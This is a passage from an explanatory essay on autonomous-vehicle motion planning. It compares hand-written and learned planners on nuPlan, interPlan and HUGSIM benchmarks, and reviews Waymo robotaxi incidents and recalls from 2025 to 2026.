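Suppose a planner drifts to the right by 20 centimetres a second. In an open-loop test, every new plan starts from the human driver's position, so each plan is at most 60 centimetres off at three seconds and scores well. In a closed-loop test, the error accumulates. After 15 seconds, the length of a nuPlan scenario, the car is three metres to the right, in the next lane or off the road.

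A planner can also score poorly in an open-loop test for behaviour that matters little in a closed-loop one. If it waits two seconds longer than the human driver at a junction, it may end up 20 metres behind. nuPlan's open-loop test counts a plan as a miss if it is more than 16 metres from the human's position after eight seconds, and a scenario scores zero if more than 30 per cent of its plans miss. In a closed-loop test, the same hesitation only slightly reduces the planner's progress.

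*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan benchmark, reports scores for driving behind a long vehicle. A rule-based planner that follows its lane scored 0.54 in the open-loop test, the lowest of four planners, but 0.99 in a closed-loop test, where the planner has to drive. Another planner scored 0.74 in the open-loop test and 0.17 in the closed-loop test. Most entries in nuPlan's 2023 contest also did well in the open-loop test and much worse in closed-loop tests.

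Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, called predicting a human driver's path (open-loop) and driving the car (closed-loop) "fundamentally misaligned" tasks. Their *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) reports that changing a learned planner called GC-PGP raised its open-loop score from 83 to 84 out of 100 but cut its closed-loop score from 55 to 49. They also trained PDM-Open, a small network that receives only the centreline of the lane and the car's own recent motion. It predicted the human's path better than all the other planners they tried, despite having no information about other vehicles. Closed-loop scores are therefore better evidence of how well a planner drives.

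### How PDM-Closed chooses a path

The best-known hand-written planner of this period is Dauner and colleagues' PDM-Closed. It works as follows.

1. It searches the map for lanes that lead to the destination and takes their centreline.
2. It forecasts where nearby vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists will go. It treats a junction with a red light as a stationary obstacle.
3. It makes fifteen proposals by combining three lines (the centreline and the lines one metre to its left and right) with five target speeds, from a fifth of the speed limit to the full limit.
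4. It simulates each proposal for four seconds.
5. It scores the results and takes the best one. If it expects even that one to collide within two seconds, it brakes hard instead.

Along each line, the car's speed follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000 for following the vehicle ahead:

$$\text{acceleration} = a\,(1 - r^{\delta} - g^2)$$

$$r = v/v_0, \qquad g = s^*/s, \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

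Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its target speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead, $\Delta v$ how fast the gap is closing, and $s^*$ the gap the car should have. PDM-Closed sets the maximum acceleration $a$ to 1.5 m/s², the normal braking $b$ to 3 m/s², the standing gap $s_0$ to 1 metre, the time gap $T$ to 1.5 seconds, and $\delta$ to 10.

If the car is travelling at 10 metres a second, with a target speed of 15, and is 16 metres behind another car also travelling at 10, then $s^*$ is 1 + 15 = 16 metres, the bracket is almost zero, and the car holds its speed. If the car ahead slows to 6 metres a second, $s^*$ grows to about 25 metres and the car brakes at 2.3 m/s². The formula is designed for ordinary following, not the worst case. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, with the values used earlier, would require a gap of about 23 metres at 10 metres a second.

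The score for each proposal is

$$M \times \frac{5S + 5P + 2C}{12}$$

$M$ is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, leaves the road or drives far into oncoming traffic. It is one half for some lesser faults and 1 otherwise. $S$ is 1 if the car always stays at least about a second away from a collision, and 0 if it doesn't. $P$ is the car's progress relative to that of the best proposal that commits no such fault, and $C$ is 1 if the ride is comfortable.

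Suppose a parked van sticks out half a metre into the lane. If the car follows the centreline, it has to stop behind the van and makes, say, a fifth of the possible progress, which gives a score of (5 + 1 + 2)/12 = 0.67. If it drives one metre to the left of the centreline, it can pass at full speed and scores 1. Even if it made only three fifths of that progress, it would score 0.83. The car therefore moves left and passes, although it has no rule about vans. But if the van fills the lane, all fifteen proposals end behind it and the car waits.

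The winning entry in the 2023 contest combined the rule-based PDM-Closed with a version of GC-PGP, a learned planner, though later papers often call PDM-Closed the winner. According to *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024), the learned part corrected only the distant part of the path. On its own, it scored 84 in the open-loop test and about 50 in the closed-loop tests, while the combination scored 84 and about 92. This suggests that the strong closed-loop result came from the rules and that the network helped the open-loop score by predicting where a person would have driven.

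### Why a car that stays in its lane came first

Most nuPlan scenarios are ordinary. On Val14, a common set of 1,118 scenarios, PDM-Closed scores about 92, close to the 94 for the recorded human driving. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) therefore built interPlan, a set of 80 harder scenarios. They added construction sites, crashed cars, parked vehicles and jaywalkers to nuPlan recordings, or gave the car a destination that required a lane change.

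Rule-based planners still scored highest. PDM-Closed scored 42, and two simpler rule-based planners scored 31. The best learned planners, PDM-Open and DTPP, scored 25, and three other learned planners scored 11 or less. PDM-Closed came first even though it can't change lanes. It scored 62 on the 30 lane-change scenarios without reaching the target lane in any of them.

This happens because colliding or getting stuck behind an obstacle reduces a scenario's score to zero, while missing a lane change only lowers one part of a weighted average that also includes comfort, speed and safe distance. A car that drives smoothly past its turning therefore keeps most of its points. If a successful lane change scored 100 and a failed attempt scored zero, trying would raise a planner's average score only if it succeeded more than 62 per cent of the time.

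The lane-change scenarios supplied more than half of PDM-Closed's points. If those scenarios had scored zero whenever the car missed its lane, the planner's total would have fallen from 42 to about 19. On the other 50 scenarios, PDM-Closed averaged 30, against 23 for PDM-Open and 18 for DTPP, but its lead came from ten scenarios in which the car could pass a parked vehicle by shifting slightly within its lane. On the remaining 40, which involved construction sites, accidents, jaywalkers and vehicles the car had to overtake, all three planners averaged 19 or 20.

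The scoring is defensible, because missing a turning delays a trip by a few minutes, which is less serious than a collision. PDM-Open avoided a collision in only 43 per cent of the lane-change scenarios. A rule-based planner with an added formula for lane changes reached the target lane in 52 per cent of the scenarios but collided in a fifth of them. So interPlan is good evidence that the learned planners of 2024 were often unsafe in unfamiliar scenes, but weak evidence that hand-written planners could handle them.

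PDM-Closed also scored lower than plain IDM with jaywalkers, 48 to 66. It had a rule for people in the road, but Hallgarten and colleagues found that it evaluated possible speeds only two seconds ahead, and in two scenarios the pedestrian came within that horizon too late to avoid a collision.

### A few more general rules

Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *RAD-LAD*, asked how many of these failures came from simple omissions in PDM-Closed. They extended it into a planner called RAD, with five changes:

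- It searches for a route at every time step instead of only at the start.
- It also proposes paths along neighbouring lanes, including lanes for oncoming traffic.
- It gives credit for getting closer to the destination.
- It adds a stock of typical paths taken from recorded driving.
- When something blocks the way, it reduces the penalty for entering the wrong lane or leaving the marked road.

The last change is the kind of exception that Optimus Ride's car lacked when it waited behind a stopped vehicle in Boston.

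RAD scored 72 on interPlan. It also beat PDM-Closed by about five points on Test14-Hard, a set of nuPlan scenarios that other researchers had selected because PDM-Closed did badly in them. The two planners scored nearly the same on Val14. Ghosh and colleagues concluded that many supposedly hard scenarios had only required a lane change or a new route.

This bears on argument A4, which says that each new rule covers little. Being able to use the next lane helps with roadworks, crashed cars and parked lorries, so it resembles the case in which one of Koopman's fixes repairs many kinds of surprise. However, RAD's designers knew what interPlan tested, although they tried out the individual changes on scenarios outside the benchmark. RAD's stock of paths also comes from data, so people wrote the rules for choosing a path but not all of the candidate paths.

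Ghosh and colleagues also built LAD, a planner based on a small language model. It can produce a path about twenty times a second, or ten times with a short explanation. LAD scored 40 on interPlan, and a combination of the two planners scored 74. Ghosh and colleagues argue that rules probably can't handle scenes that depend on social norms or unclear priority, and that language can. The combined score is weak evidence for this, because a two-point gain on 80 scenarios amounts to between one and two extra scenarios at full marks.

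### Traffic that reacts more like people

In nuPlan's usual closed-loop test with reactive traffic, the other cars also follow IDM, so they respond to whatever is directly ahead in their lane and ignore a car merging beside them. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced IDM in the most relevant of these cars with a model trained to move as recorded drivers do, then tested the same planners in both kinds of traffic.

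On Test14-Hard, PDM-Closed fell from 75.2 to 67.3 while Diffusion Planner, a learned planner, rose from 68.8 to 75.7, reversing their ranking. On a random selection of scenarios, PDM-Closed still led by 90.6 to 88.5.

When Peng and colleagues replayed the human driver's path on the random set, it scored 94 in the new traffic but only 76 among the old IDM cars, where PDM-Closed, a lane-following formula, scored 92. This suggests that the old traffic was misleading and that the test was probably measuring how well a planner suits artificial traffic.

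But the new traffic may be biased too. Its model imitates recorded drivers, as most learned planners do, which could give those planners an advantage. Peng and colleagues also used Diffusion Planner to drive the test car when they measured how realistic the traffic was. However, one older learned planner scored slightly lower on both sets after the change.

### Sixteen textbook planners with a network's eyes

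All these tests give the planner nearly correct positions for everything it needs to know about. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested hand-written planners on the less reliable output of a trained perception system.

UniAD, published in 2023, is an end-to-end model, meaning it learns to turn camera images into a path. Unlike some such models, it produces intermediate results that another program can read, including detected vehicles, forecasts of their movements and an outline of the road. Look kept this perception unchanged and replaced only the planner. The original planner and its replacements all sent six points, half a second apart, to the same controller, so any difference in driving came from the planning.

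Look built the replacements from standard methods. Four of these choose where to go:

- The first follows a reference line along the road and ignores obstacles.
- A* finds the cheapest route across a grid of half-metre squares.
- Hybrid A* does much the same, but uses only curves that a car can steer.
- RRT* grows a tree of random possible routes and keeps improving it.

Another four methods set the car's motion along that route. The first compares ready-made curves, and the second adjusts steering and speed mathematically to reduce a total penalty. The third keeps the route fixed and searches for a safe speed, and the fourth considers only speeds and turns that the car can reach within half a second. Combining each route method with each motion method gives sixteen planners.

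The main test used HUGSIM, a simulator that generates realistic camera images from recorded drives and inserts extra cars. Its score, from 0 to 100, is the share of the route completed multiplied by an average for safety and comfort. Over 436 scenarios, UniAD's own planner scored 32.0. Nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher and seven scored lower, though only six of the gains and two of the losses were larger than two standard errors. The best planner, which combined hybrid A* with mathematical optimisation, scored 41.8. RRT* with the same optimisation scored 41.0, so the result did not depend on one combination. Look had tuned the planners on other data and did not adjust them for HUGSIM.

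The gain depended on what the inserted car did.

| Inserted car | UniAD's planner | Best textbook planner | Gain, with standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 26.6 | 45.4 | 18.8 ± 4.2 |
| Comes towards the vehicle | 12.5 | 30.3 | 17.8 ± 4.1 |
| Crosses | 22.0 | 37.1 | 15.1 ± 8.0 |
| Drives the same way | 44.0 | 54.9 | 10.8 ± 3.4 |
| Several types | 21.1 | 30.9 | 9.8 ± 5.4 |
| None | 59.3 | 67.4 | 8.1 ± 3.0 |
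| Steers at the vehicle | 13.9 | 12.9 | −1.0 ± 2.8 |

UniAD's planner hit the standing car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the textbook planner hit it in 13. The rule involved is very general. Any object that perception detects occupies space, so the route has to go around it.

The rules were correct but didn't help against a car that steered at the vehicle, because UniAD's forecast wrongly showed that car continuing on its way. The planner therefore kept clear of a place where the other car wasn't going to be. In the worst losses, UniAD's planner drove faster and had already passed when the other car arrived, while the slower textbook planner was still there.

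The textbook planner started more slowly than UniAD's planner, but this caution explains only part of its overall gain. Its advantage was 14.6 points in the scenarios where their speeds were almost the same, and only 4.0 points where it was much slower.

Look's design also separates some planning errors from perception errors. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so UniAD's planner was at fault. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the results don't show whether perception or planning caused the crash. Rerunning the planners with the simulator's true positions would help to settle this, but Look did not do so.

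UniAD is also an old model. A newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same 436 scenarios, three points above the best textbook planner. Its advantage came from the easy and medium scenarios. In the hard group, which has many inserted cars, the textbook planner led by 34.8 to 30.6, and in the extreme group, where most inserted cars steer at the planner's vehicle, the two scored almost the same. Reported scores for other learned systems reach 54.7, but on different versions of the simulator or different scenarios. UniAD's score varied between 25.7 and 34.5 across such versions, so a difference of a few points between results from different versions means little.

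HUGSIM also suits the textbook planners because it doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane. On nuPlan, which does, the planner that won on HUGSIM scored 81.6 on Val14 with replayed traffic. A simpler planner that followed the mapped route scored 90.0, close to PDM-Closed's 92.8. Unlike PDM-Closed, the simpler planner did not use a near copy of nuPlan's scoring formula to choose its paths, so hand-written rules can do well on nuPlan without one.

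Look's open-loop results are another reason to be cautious about such tests. One textbook planner came closer to the human's path than UniAD's planner, with an error of 0.735 metres against 0.947. It collided less often than UniAD's planner under a strict definition of a collision (0.14 per cent of cases against 0.53), but more often under UniAD's coarser definition (0.75 per cent against 0.28).

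### The results together

This table gives leading scores for each kind of planner, with some others for comparison. Scores in different rows come from different tests, so they aren't comparable. The dagger marks a score that isn't comparable even within its row, because it comes from a different simulator version or different scenarios. "IDM traffic" means the other cars follow the simple formula.

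| Test | Hand-written | Learned | Combined | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14, IDM traffic | PDM-Closed 92.1 | CaRL 90.6 | Diffusion Planner with rules 92.9 | Look |
| Test14-Hard, IDM traffic | RAD 80.5, Look's best 79.3, PDM-Closed 75.2 | LAD 70.8 | Diffusion Planner with rules 82.0 | Ghosh and colleagues, Look |
| Test14-Hard, learned traffic | PDM-Closed 67.3 | Diffusion Planner 75.7 | PDM-Closed with a network 67.4 | Peng and colleagues |
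| interPlan | RAD 72, PDM-Closed 42 | LAD 40 | RAD-LAD 74 | Ghosh and colleagues |
| HUGSIM, with trained perception | Look's best 41.8 | WA-JEPA 44.9, UniAD 32.0, TerraTransfer++ 54.7† | – | Look |

Hand-written planners lead learned ones in three rows and trail in two. They trail in the tests with more realistic traffic and with trained perception, which are closer to real driving. This is a reason for caution about the older nuPlan results, but it isn't decisive, because the gap on HUGSIM is small and none of these studies tested RAD in the learned traffic.

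### Rules and learning in one car

The strongest planners on nuPlan combine rules with learning, and there are several ways to do it.

One hybrid approach lets a network propose paths and uses rules to select or adjust them. Adding rules raised Diffusion Planner's score from 69.2 to 82.0 on Test14-Hard and from 82.8 to 92.9 on Val14. Part of this gain probably comes from scoring candidate paths much as the benchmark does, but checking whether a path causes a collision or leaves the road is also useful on real streets.

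Another approach is to let a language model choose what to do while rules control how the car does it. In Hallgarten and colleagues' version, the model picked one of five behaviours once a second, such as overtaking or waiting, and PDM-Closed carried it out. With a small open model, this raised the interPlan score from 42 to 53. The car reached the target lane in 43 per cent of lane-change scenarios instead of none, but it collided in 13 per cent of them. With GPT-3.5, the score was 40, slightly worse than without a language model. When the models produced the path themselves, they scored between 16 and 22. The combined planner often switched between overtaking and waiting until it was stuck behind an obstacle.

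*LiloDriver* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model more sparingly. It groups similar scenes from past driving and searches for the best settings for each group, such as the gap to the car ahead and the maximum braking. For a new scene, the model uses similar examples to pick the settings, and a version of PDM-Closed drives. LiloDriver scored 73.1 on Test14-Hard with replayed traffic, compared with 65.1 for PDM-Closed with fixed settings and 72.7 for PlanTF, a purely learned planner. The model chooses settings only every 15 seconds, the length of a nuPlan scenario, so it adjusts the style of driving but can't respond to a sudden event.

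Hand-written rules can also serve only as a check on a learned planner. Look mentions SafetyNet and InterFuser, which use such rules to test or limit the learned planner's path. It recommends a similar design, in which a learned planner proposes a path and an explicit test compares the planned position with every vehicle's forecast position at each moment. As in SanDRA, the rules then only have to reject dangerous movements. The check still fails if perception misses an object or the forecast is wrong.

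Companies have also moved towards learned planners. In early 2024, Tesla began giving customers software in which a trained network replaced hand-written code for driving on city streets. A company's choice is weaker evidence than a controlled test, because companies usually change the data, perception and other things at the same time as the planner. Look's experiment avoided this problem by changing only the planner.

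### What a simulator's score leaves out

The collections of rare scenarios are small. By the rule of three, a planner that passed all 80 interPlan scenarios could still fail in nearly 4 per cent of similar ones. This estimate assumes a random sample, but Hallgarten and colleagues designed the scenarios by hand or with simple formulas. Testing on them can reveal that a planner lacks some ability, but not how often a car in a city would need it.

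Choosing scenarios by one planner's failures biases comparisons against that planner. PDM-Closed is bound to score badly on Test14-Hard, which was selected this way, and a rival with different weaknesses will look better. This method also selects scenarios in which the simulator is at fault. Hallgarten and colleagues examined 51 Val14 scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 20, the car had started in an impossible position or an object had suddenly appeared in front of it. In eight more, the simulated traffic behaved unrealistically, for example by running a red light. So more than half of these apparent failures were weak evidence about the planner.

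The simulators are also too crude to measure rare crashes. In Dauner and colleagues' results, even a replay of the human drivers' paths lost about 1 per cent of the points for avoiding collisions that were the car's fault. If each loss were a full collision, that would mean one about every 25 minutes of driving, so the losses are presumably simulation errors. PDM-Closed with its learned correction lost about 2 per cent. Such a test can detect a difference of one collision in a hundred short scenarios, but not one in a million, which is much closer to what matters for a driverless taxi.

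Perception is the largest omission from these tests. Apart from Look's test on HUGSIM, the closed-loop results above assume that the car already has an accurate list of the objects around it, which Uber's software in Tempe did not have. HUGSIM includes perception errors, but it inserts only cars. None of interPlan's eight kinds of scenario has a police officer directing traffic, so even a planner with a perfect score there might not go when an officer waves it through a red light.

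## What driverless taxis met as they spread, 2025 to 2026

Real streets have things the simulators leave out, including police officers, floods and badly placed traffic cones. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest trial so far, selling rides in driverless taxis. In November 2025 it served San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). A year later, Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counted 15 metropolitan areas. Waymo chooses the places, roads and weather in which its cars drive, so its growth tests whether an operator can pick a domain with few surprises.

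### Learned and hand-written parts

Waymo's record is only indirect evidence about hand-written rules. Its most detailed public accounts of its failures are recall filings. These recalls are usually software updates to cars Waymo owns, but the company must still report the safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency. The filings give dates, causes and remedies, but they don't show which decisions come from trained models and which follow hand-written rules.

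The filing on school buses, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), comes closest to showing which parts of the software are hand-written rules and which are trained models. Waymo writes that it designed its software to include "features that avoid impeding progress of priority vehicles", such as buses. It also mentions a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. The features sound like rules and the prediction method sounds like a trained model, but the filing confirms neither.

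Waymo's driver is probably largely learned, since the industry has moved towards learned planners. Its failures are therefore evidence that a long tail exists and that training hasn't removed it. They don't show whether hand-written rules would have done better. But a rule-based planner on the same streets would meet the same buses and officers, so the failures do indicate which situations its rules would have to cover.

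| Situation | Date | What the cars did | First response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | From September 2025 | Stopped or slowed, then drove on while the bus's stop arm was out | Software update in November 2025 | More violations, and a new federal inquiry in November 2026 |
| Power failure in San Francisco | December 2025 | Stalled at dead traffic lights | Waymo shut down the service | Staff retrieved at least 63 cars |
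| Flooded road | 20 April 2026 | Detected deep water and slowed, but didn't stop | Limits on where and when cars drive | Pauses in Georgia and Texas in May |
| Freeway works | April and May 2026 | Drove into closed lanes | Limits on freeway driving, then a software update in June | New incidents in October and November |
| Police hand signals | 8 May 2026 | Stopped, then moved off when the officer was out of view | Software update, completed on 6 November | Recall filed on 19 November |
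| Police slowing freeway traffic | 6 November 2026 | Tried to pass | California barred Waymo from freeways | Waymo suspended freeway rides nationally |

### A bus that cars must neither pass nor delay

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or holding out its stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars stopped, but some drove on while the bus was still signaling.

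Waymo traced this to a software release of 20 August 2025. While a car waited, its software checked whether the car was holding up the school bus or another priority vehicle. The release's new prediction method sometimes wrongly indicated that it was, and an older feature for keeping out of a bus's way then moved the car forward. That feature had not caused this problem before.

In terms of the six junction rules, two instructions conflicted and the wrong one had priority. Waymo changed the order so that staying stopped for the bus outranks getting out of the way. XCON's maintainers had faced the same kind of dependence between parts. If the prediction method was a trained model, replacing rules with training didn't remove this difficulty.

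Waymo linked this fault to 12 police citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and to no collisions. Its cars were then driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA (2025). That is roughly one citation every 1.2 million miles. The agency had opened its inquiry after a single reported incident, and reasoned from the mileage that there had probably been others. How often the cars drove past a stopped school bus when they met one would be a more useful figure than the rate per mile. If they rarely met one, a serious fault could produce very few citations.

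The update reached every car by 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. The NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that schools in Austin documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began to review whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents it knew of happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had made further improvements and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that period, and a violation can lead to a citation only if someone notices it.

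Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Tekedra Mawakana, one of Waymo's two chief executives, had called a September incident an "edge case". Waymo had written or trained behaviour specifically for school buses, so the incident wasn't an edge case in the sense used here. Like the crash in Tempe, it involved a foreseen situation that the car handled badly.

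### Dead lights and deep water

In December 2025 a fire cut the power to traffic lights in San Francisco, and Waymo's taxis stalled at them. The cars blocked streets and held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, according to *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026), a summary by the news aggregator HeadTopics. Waymo shut down the service, and staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

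A rule for a failed traffic light is easy to write, and the German junction rules include one. One car waiting at a dark junction does little harm, but dozens waiting at the same time can close a district to fire engines. Events in San Francisco showed that a fallback must also be safe when one cause stops many cars, whereas the usual test considers only one car.

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to deep floodwater on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and carried on at reduced speed. Unlike MYCIN with the cholera patient, the software detected the danger, but it responded too weakly.

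The defect affected only higher-speed roads, where a sudden stop is also risky. The sensors reported water that was "potentially" too deep, but many wet patches are harmless. A car that stopped for every one would block the road whenever it rained, so someone has to choose how certain the software must be before it stops. Waymo had no permanent remedy when it filed the recall of 3,791 cars in May. It used weather controls and map changes to keep cars off fast roads when those roads might flood.

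### Freeways opened and closed

On 12 November 2025 Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Freeways should suit rules better than city streets, because they have no junctions, no oncoming traffic on the same carriageway and normally no pedestrians. Baron reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Pierre Kreitmann, a director of software engineering, added that collisions are more severe on freeways, and that construction and police work can differ from those on ordinary streets.

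Construction caused the first problems, which Waymo describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction.

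One passenger that month, Elliot Slade, was travelling from San Mateo to San Francisco with his fiancée. He said there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and the car sped up. Police chased it until it left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

Waymo gave two causes, which could occur separately or together. The software sometimes failed to recognise the roadworks, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. For instance, a car might cross a row of cones to avoid a lorry merging beside it. That would be sensible if the cones had been left there by mistake, but not if people were working behind them.

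Waymo stopped freeway rides on 19 May and decided on 8 June to recall the 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a human driver. The new software recognised roadworks better, ranked them above other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in a construction zone. According to the recall filing, the cars returned to freeways on 25 June. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return on 29 July, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) also dates it to July, so passengers may have had to wait longer. Waymo added freeway rides in Miami in May and in Austin in September.

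The fix was not enough. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass patrol cars that were holding traffic back, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

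California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market the same day but continued testing with people behind the wheel. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV noted the November incidents had come after Waymo's corrective actions. Waymo filed another recall on 19 November, for 4,488 cars. At the end of the month, it was still working on a remedy and none of its taxis were carrying passengers on freeways. The DMV will lift its ban only when Waymo demonstrates that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar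 situations.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents in the November recall. The filings don't show how often the cars failed, because they omit the number of closures the cars handled correctly. The incident count is also misleading, because the 13 entries in April and May happened on only three days. Every car runs nearly the same software, so a row of cones that misleads one car will probably mislead the next six, while different human drivers would be less likely to all make the same mistake.

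Whether the fix failed because of Koopman's heavy-tail ceiling depends on what counts as one kind of situation. "Closed freeway lane" is a single entry on a list, but it covers scenes that look quite different on camera, such as a sign at a ramp in Phoenix and a gap between cones near San Francisco. If every layout is its own kind, each repair may cover little, but if the layouts share some feature that the software can learn to recognise, one good repair could cover most of them. Two failed attempts are only weak evidence against the second possibility.

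Some of the changes could have been known in advance. Waymo described the Phoenix works as planned, and its June remedy included operational changes to identify planned works before a car reached them. A list of closures plays much the same role as Digital's component catalogue did for XCON, except that somebody else maintains it. Of the four conditions of a closed environment, a taxi company on a freeway most clearly lacks control over change and a safe fallback.

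### Slowing down a whole freeway

The incident on Interstate 280 involved a traffic break, a manoeuvre that no closure list would contain. A patrol car switches on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap in the traffic in which crews can remove debris or clear an accident. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls that he had never heard of the practice when he moved to California. The first time he encountered one, he was confused, but he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car because an officer swerving with lights on probably did not want to be passed.

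Hogan had no rule for traffic breaks either, but he worked out what the officer wanted. A programmer could now write "do not pass a police car that is weaving across the lanes with its lights on", which would work for traffic breaks in California but wouldn't help with the next custom that nobody at the company had heard of.

General rules about distance give limited protection here. Hogan doubts that the Waymo would have hit anything, since these cars are good at avoiding collisions. He worried that a car that gets past the police could reach a stretch of road that workers believe is empty. A planner that only kept a safe gap to the patrol car might pass it safely and still defeat the purpose of the manoeuvre.

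### An officer out of view

One of the November recalls involved a police officer directing traffic at a junction, which the six rules couldn't represent. On 8 May 2026 officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and one of them signalled a Waymo to stop. It stopped, but cross traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The fullest account is in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car-enthusiast site's summary of the filing. A shorter Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, agrees with it.

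So the software recognised the officer and knew what the signal meant. What it apparently failed to do was keep the instruction once the officer was out of view. Suppose its behaviour followed this rule:

- If an officer is signalling stop, stay still.

The condition becomes false as soon as a van passes between the car and the officer, so the car is allowed to go. The Urban Challenge's state machine for four-way stops avoided this kind of error by storing which cars had arrived first. A state called Held would do the same here. The car would enter it when an officer signals stop and leave it only when an officer signals go.

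But then the lights start working again and the officer walks away without signalling to anyone. The car stays in Held indefinitely, much as the car at Turing's faulty light stayed at the line. A time limit would release it, but a queue of lorries can hide an officer for longer than any limit other drivers would tolerate. The car has to distinguish an officer who has left from one who is hidden. It could wait until it can see where the officer stood, then check that nobody is there and that the traffic is following the lights again.

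A programmer could write that rule, and a learned planner could act correctly on the same information if its training contained enough such cases. In both designs, the software has to represent something the sensors no longer detect. Uber's software in Tempe had a related fault, since it discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions.

A more general rule might also have prevented the crash. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety requires a car to drive cautiously where something may be hidden, and the other vehicle came from behind an obstruction. A car that had wrongly released itself could still have moved forward slowly enough to stop. Waymo began sending out its own update in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November.

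### Asking a person

Waymo also relies on a team of remote operators who advise a vehicle when it signals for help, as Andrew Hawkins of The Verge explains in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026). This is Templeton's control centre in practice, so Waymo's safety record depends partly on people.

In the crash of 8 May the junction looked clear, so on the published account the car had no reason to request help. On a freeway there may be too little time to request it. If an assistant needs five seconds to look at the pictures and answer, a car at 25 miles an hour travels about 56 metres in that time, and it can usually stop and wait anyway. At 70 miles an hour it travels about 156 metres, and waiting in the lane is dangerous. Hawkins makes the same point about delays on freeways, where the car may have only a fraction of a second to respond. Waymo's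 June remedy nevertheless gave assistants a larger role once a car had entered a construction zone, which makes sense if the car has already slowed down.

Assistants can also be wrong. In January 2026 a Waymo stopped behind a school bus and sent an assistant a request for help. The assistant mistakenly confirmed that no children were present, and the car drove on, according to HeadTopics. The law doesn't let a driver pass just because no child is in sight, so whether children were present may have been a poor question to put to the assistant. A rule that kept the car stopped while the stop arm was out, and that no assistant could override, would have been safer.

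A large power outage puts the heaviest load on the assistants. If each car makes one three-minute request every ten hours, a fleet of 1,000 cars keeps five assistants busy on average. Suppose the company employs 20 to be safe, and an outage forces 800 of the cars to ask before crossing each junction where the traffic lights are out. Twenty assistants can answer 400 requests an hour, so each car crosses one junction every two hours on average. Even if each answer took 30 seconds, each car would wait about 20 minutes per junction. To keep waits short, the company would need hundreds of assistants for a few evenings a year.

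These figures are invented, but they show why the average rate of requests is a poor guide to staffing when an outage, a flood or a bad software release can affect many cars at once. The remedy is to let cars handle the common part of an emergency without asking for help. For dead traffic lights, that means relying on a rule or a trained behaviour that engineers have already tested.

### Two ways to weigh the same record

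Potter reports that Waymo claims 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 per cent fewer crashes that injure anyone. A year earlier, Waymo had claimed 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries. The company compares its driverless cars' crash rate per mile with what it calls statistically comparable human benchmarks.

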